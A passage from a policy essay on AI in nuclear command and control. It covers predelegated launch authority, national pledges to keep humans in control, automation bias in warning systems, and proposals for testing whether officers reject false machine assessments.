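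A supporter could reply that every such officer might be dead, but the computer and its communication links would have to survive the same attack. If the Pentagon can build a bunker that protects a computer, it can probably build one that protects a few people, as the Soviet Union did. A computer would be cheaper to duplicate and easier to hide, so it might add something to "always", but it would have to add a lot to justify removing the last person who could refuse.

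Horowitz and colleagues suggest using automation instead to help pass a leader's orders through a damaged communications network and to process warning information faster, which leaves people more time to decide. This addresses the same danger of a president being cut off from his forces, but leaves the decision with him. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, so that judgment needs to be checked against newer evidence, but there is still no data from a real nuclear war for a system to learn from.

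Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear forces less risky:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already do something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against a clear truth
- everything else works if the AI fails
- some independent safeguard can limit the damage

A machine delegate would fail nearly all of them. It might pass the last, because a device that destroyed missiles in flight could limit the damage from a mistaken launch. Lin says such a device would make an automatic launcher less dangerous, though he does not recommend building one.

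He is more positive about using AI to monitor the people who hold authority. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone with access to nuclear weapons for signs such as financial trouble, drug use or mental illness. Software could search this large volume of information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm someone's identity, for example from the way they walk. These tools address the risk that a human delegate is unreliable, which is one of the better reasons for wanting a machine. A mistake by the software would normally lead to an interview.

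Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, considers automatic launch authority a grave risk but a fairly easy one to prohibit. He worries more about AI that reaches nuclear decisions indirectly. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many other networks feed information into them. A language model might help write an intelligence assessment that later shapes a nuclear recommendation, without anyone telling the decision-maker that a model was used.

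His concern applies to human delegates too. A general who had lost contact with Washington would rely on whatever displays and assessments he still had. If software had produced them, and he had no time or means to check them, he would be applying his judgment to conclusions a machine had drawn.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, accepts that a computer must not make the launch decision but wants AI to advise on it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a model that predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. It might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input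 among several.

Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people. But no one can check whether they do, because testing a 10% forecast takes many similar cases, and there have been none. The figures could also make a frightened commander more confident than the evidence justifies. A model that only listed possible responses, without percentages, might still help him notice one he had missed.

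Orlando ends with an argument that partly favours delegating to a machine. He thinks governments should urgently discuss a ban on AI launch decisions, but he also thinks nobody could be certain of compliance. He suggests that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker who suspects retaliation will be automatic is less likely to strike. If so, a country could gain some of the benefit of a dead hand without building one.

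The same suspicion could help an aggressor. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Participants considered a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes, and were randomly told that the threat was either automated or under human control. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat, and made the politicians nine points more likely to favour backing down, although the politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

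Fear for their own retaliatory forces may tempt states to automate nuclear launch more than any advantage in making threats. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after an attack. If so, the temptation would be strongest in states with small arsenals whose leaders fear decapitation, such as North Korea, which may also be less able to test such a system properly. Better American submarines and communications would reduce the United States' incentive to automate but would not reassure North Korea, and might frighten it further if they made an American first strike look easier.

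## What promises of human control cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, updated in July 2026, quotes pledges from the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea, whose 2022 law provides for an automatic strike. The promises rule out less than they seem to, and Eisenhower's instructions to his generals would have satisfied nearly all of them.

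### What each government promised

In January 2021 a US federal commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, suggested a similar commitment later that year, when he was at the White House. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let a machine decide. He thinks the American pledge got into the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 partly because the officials had more important things to argue about.

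That review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. The promise therefore covers a simple automatic switch as well as a neural network. He also notes that the State Department put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

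In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the steps that inform the decision and those that carry it out. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the National Security Council, describes this as the same sentence appearing in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement. He still considers it a success because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

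Congress used different wording again in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under section 1638, AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This protects the role of the people who carry out an order, such as a missile crew, but does not cover how the president reaches the decision. Section 1638 is part of a statute, but it declares a policy and uses the word "should".

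| Text | What people must control | Which people | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | The weapons, at all times | Politicians ("human political control") | National policy |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Unspecified | Political pledge |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same | The president decides, and others inform and execute | National policy |
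| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision | Unspecified | Political pledge |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Unspecified | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole command system | Unspecified | Not binding |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Unspecified, with oversight by the top leadership | Political pledge |

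In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but dropped the earlier reference to all critical actions. On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the process would now satisfy the promise. The change may be only editorial, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation.

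A month later, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. His memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

In comments to the United Nations on military AI, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal meaning. Pakistan supports the phrase. Russia's own report to the 2026 NPT conference uses even vaguer language, giving an assurance that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role".

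The UN General Assembly asked for more than any of these governments had offered. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states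 should debate the issue among themselves first.

These votes are weak evidence that anyone wants machines to launch missiles, because most of the same governments had already promised not to let them. RSIS suggests that they wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American explanation of another vote supports this. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Washington opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it might lead to "a global governance regime". Washington had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

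Little changed in 2026. The NPT conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The United States thought the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules are now looking to a summit on military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

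### Which human decides

A promise that a human will decide does not specify which human. Eisenhower's instructions allowed a general cut off from the country's leaders to retaliate after a confirmed nuclear attack. That arrangement would satisfy the promise, because people would have informed the decision, made it and carried it out. Furtherance would also satisfy it, as would Perimeter as the Soviet Union apparently ran it.

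American officials sometimes go further than the texts in what they promise. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer responsible for nuclear matters, told an audience in March 2025 that a human would always decide and that the human would be the president. Taken literally, this rules out predelegation, but it is compatible with predelegation on Feaver and Geers's theory that a standing instruction is itself the president's decision. President Johnson was just as categorical in 1964.

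Britain and China are more specific. Britain promised "political" control, which would be hard to reconcile with a letter of last resort that left the choice to a submarine captain. In China, as AI Frontiers explains, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. However, this is a rule of China's own command system, and Xi did not promise Biden that he would keep it.

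The theory of advance decisions can also apply to machines. If a president can decide now and leave the execution to a general, he could claim to do the same with a computer. A Russian leader who activated Perimeter in its reported automatic mode might argue that his own judgment had been decisive, as Russia's pledge requires. The American wording makes this argument harder because it also requires a human for execution. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" only if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets, but the nuclear states have not agreed on any definition.

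McGuire and Vaddi, who both worked on the American pledge, think it applies mainly to the first use of a nuclear weapon. McGuire thinks leaders will inevitably delegate later decisions and that AI may make some of them, but he would still firmly rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a single attack option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their targets without his further approval. This resembles predelegation because the president gives one general approval and does not settle the details. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system can do this today.

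### When the officer cannot check the machine

Suppose a commander with predelegated authority has lost contact with Washington, and missiles may reach his headquarters in eight minutes. Software has combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single line on his screen giving a 97% chance that the attack is real. He could telephone the radar sites, as NORAD staff did during the false alarm of November 1979. But if six sites feed the software and each call takes two minutes, he can reach only four of them. He may also find that nobody at the sites has read the raw signals for years, because the software took over that work.

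The commander still has the formal authority to refuse to fire, but he no longer has a way to find out whether he should.

A system in which software informs the launch decision but a person makes it would satisfy the US–China statement. The American promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is more demanding because it also covers the actions that inform a decision. Having an analyst glance at the software's conclusion before passing it on might still meet that promise, because the review did not define how much a human has to understand or check.

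Let *a* be the chance that the officer accepts a false warning, and *b* the chance that he accepts a true one. If the software produces *f* false warnings a year, he will launch by mistake *f* × *a* times a year. When *a* is 1, the rate is the same as if the software fired the missiles itself. If he refuses every warning, both *a* and *b* are zero, and the country loses its ability to retaliate. His judgment therefore helps only if *b* is clearly higher than *a*. The pledges require an officer but set no standard for *a* or *b*.

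Automation bias is a reason to fear that *a* would be high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where about 30 specialists and officials discussed a large body of research in which people trust a machine's output over a human's and follow its instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under the time pressure and stress of a crisis.

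Petrov is a counterexample, but he doubted his system partly because it was new. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it when it was wrong. The workshop's participants also worried that people would lose the skill to do the work themselves.

Software can also limit the officer's choices. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out more creative options. An officer who picks from such a menu still makes a decision, but he may never learn what else he could have done.

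### What American commanders want from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave the clearest example in November 2024. If a president asked for an attack option that planners had not prepared, Cotton would have to ask the president to wait a couple of hours. Cotton hoped AI would cut this to a few minutes. He also wanted AI to help with intelligence and tracking the status of his forces, but he insisted that his headquarters would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*.

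Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI could find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. No human operator, he said, could tell which route was safe in a damaged network with signals going in a hundred directions. If this use of AI worked, the president would be less likely to lose contact with the forces, and so would have less reason to give anyone standing permission to launch.

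Neuman gave the human a modest role. He wanted a person in the loop to make sure the data was right, because AI is only as good as its data. An officer can do that only if he has another source to compare the data with. If he sees only the software's output, he will miss corrupted data just as the software did.

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who spoke at the same event, suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and spot cyber threats. The workshop's participants considered maintenance a low-risk use, but thought war planning, targeting and support for the launch decision were riskier. Cotton's faster planning is therefore one of the uses that worried them.

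Accounts of what is already in service seem to conflict. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. The workshop had concluded seven months earlier that AI was already in them, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The accounts probably conflict because they define AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists includes "classic AI", or programs that follow fixed rules, such as those that merge data from several command centres. RSIS uses the term only for systems that learn from large data sets. A promise about AI could therefore cover equipment that has been running for decades or almost nothing now in use, depending on which definition a government chooses.

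Learning systems are being developed for missile warning. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to help the Space Force filter out false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

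Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues on protecting command networks from cyber attack. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. Workshop participants saw this as a chance to set rules before new equipment arrives.

Rules that cover only nuclear systems might not be enough. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. AI software that officials approved for conventional operations could then affect nuclear ones, without anyone having decided to use it there.

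### Making human control testable

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if agreements between states turn the principle into operational safeguards. The United States also has work to do domestically, since the workshop's participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command.

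The Federation of American Scientists recommended that officials write such metrics and build human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine. Designers would mark which inputs come from a machine and keep AI out of the most sensitive functions, including launch authority. Officials would also have to compare each proposal to use AI with alternatives that do not.

That comparison is probably the most useful of these ideas. Officials often justify AI as a way to give the president more time, but he could also gain time by deciding not to launch on warning, if enough submarines would survive an attack. Some participants feared that AI might leave him less time, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions.

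The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for independent, periodic reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Reviewers would look for ways nuclear weapons might be used by accident or without authority, and would also examine AI in systems that feed information to decision-makers. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment worked largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The organization doubts that either assumption still holds.

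The Kirkpatrick commission of 1992, which preceded the locks on American submarine missiles, is a good precedent for a review that leads to change. But much of its report is still secret, so outsiders can't tell which of its warnings the government ignored.

A review would also need a standard, which could be based on the two numbers in the commander's case. Examiners could insert false machine assessments into exercises without warning and count how many the officers accept, then do the same with assessments of a simulated real attack. If officers rejected 59 false assessments in a row, the examiners could be 95% confident that officers accept fewer than about 5% of false assessments, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If officers accepted nearly all the false assessments, the government would know that their review was a formality.

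Exercises have limits, because officers who expect a trick may be more sceptical than they would be in a war, and Shanahan cautions that no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. He also wants intelligence officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A commander would then know what to be wary of, but would not have more time to check it.

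The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons. Inspectors can count silos but can't see whether an officer feels free to refuse an order, and programmers could change the software after an inspection. Governments might then assume the worst, for example that a rival has connected its warning sensors to its launch system.

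This objection is strong against a treaty but weaker against national reviews, because a country that finds its officers accept false warnings is safer if it fixes the problem, even if its rivals do not. A shared standard could still help. The workshop proposed that nuclear states begin talks with common terms and confidence-building measures, which need less proof than a ban.

Other critics worry that strict rules would exclude software that improves human control. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in warning and detection. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares an AI adviser with the current situation, in which a president has only a handful of minutes to decide. Software that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of several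 tailored options might help him choose more carefully, though he would do better still with experienced advisers and a few days.

The case is most convincing for tools that give people a reason to doubt a warning. Agahi describes software that would compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor was behaving strangely. Such a tool might have caught the faulty chip behind the false alarm of June 1980. Examiners could test whether the software helps by running the same exercise with and without it. The software gives officers more control if it helps them reject more false warnings while still accepting true ones, and less if it leads them to accept every warning, even though the same officer signs the order either way.
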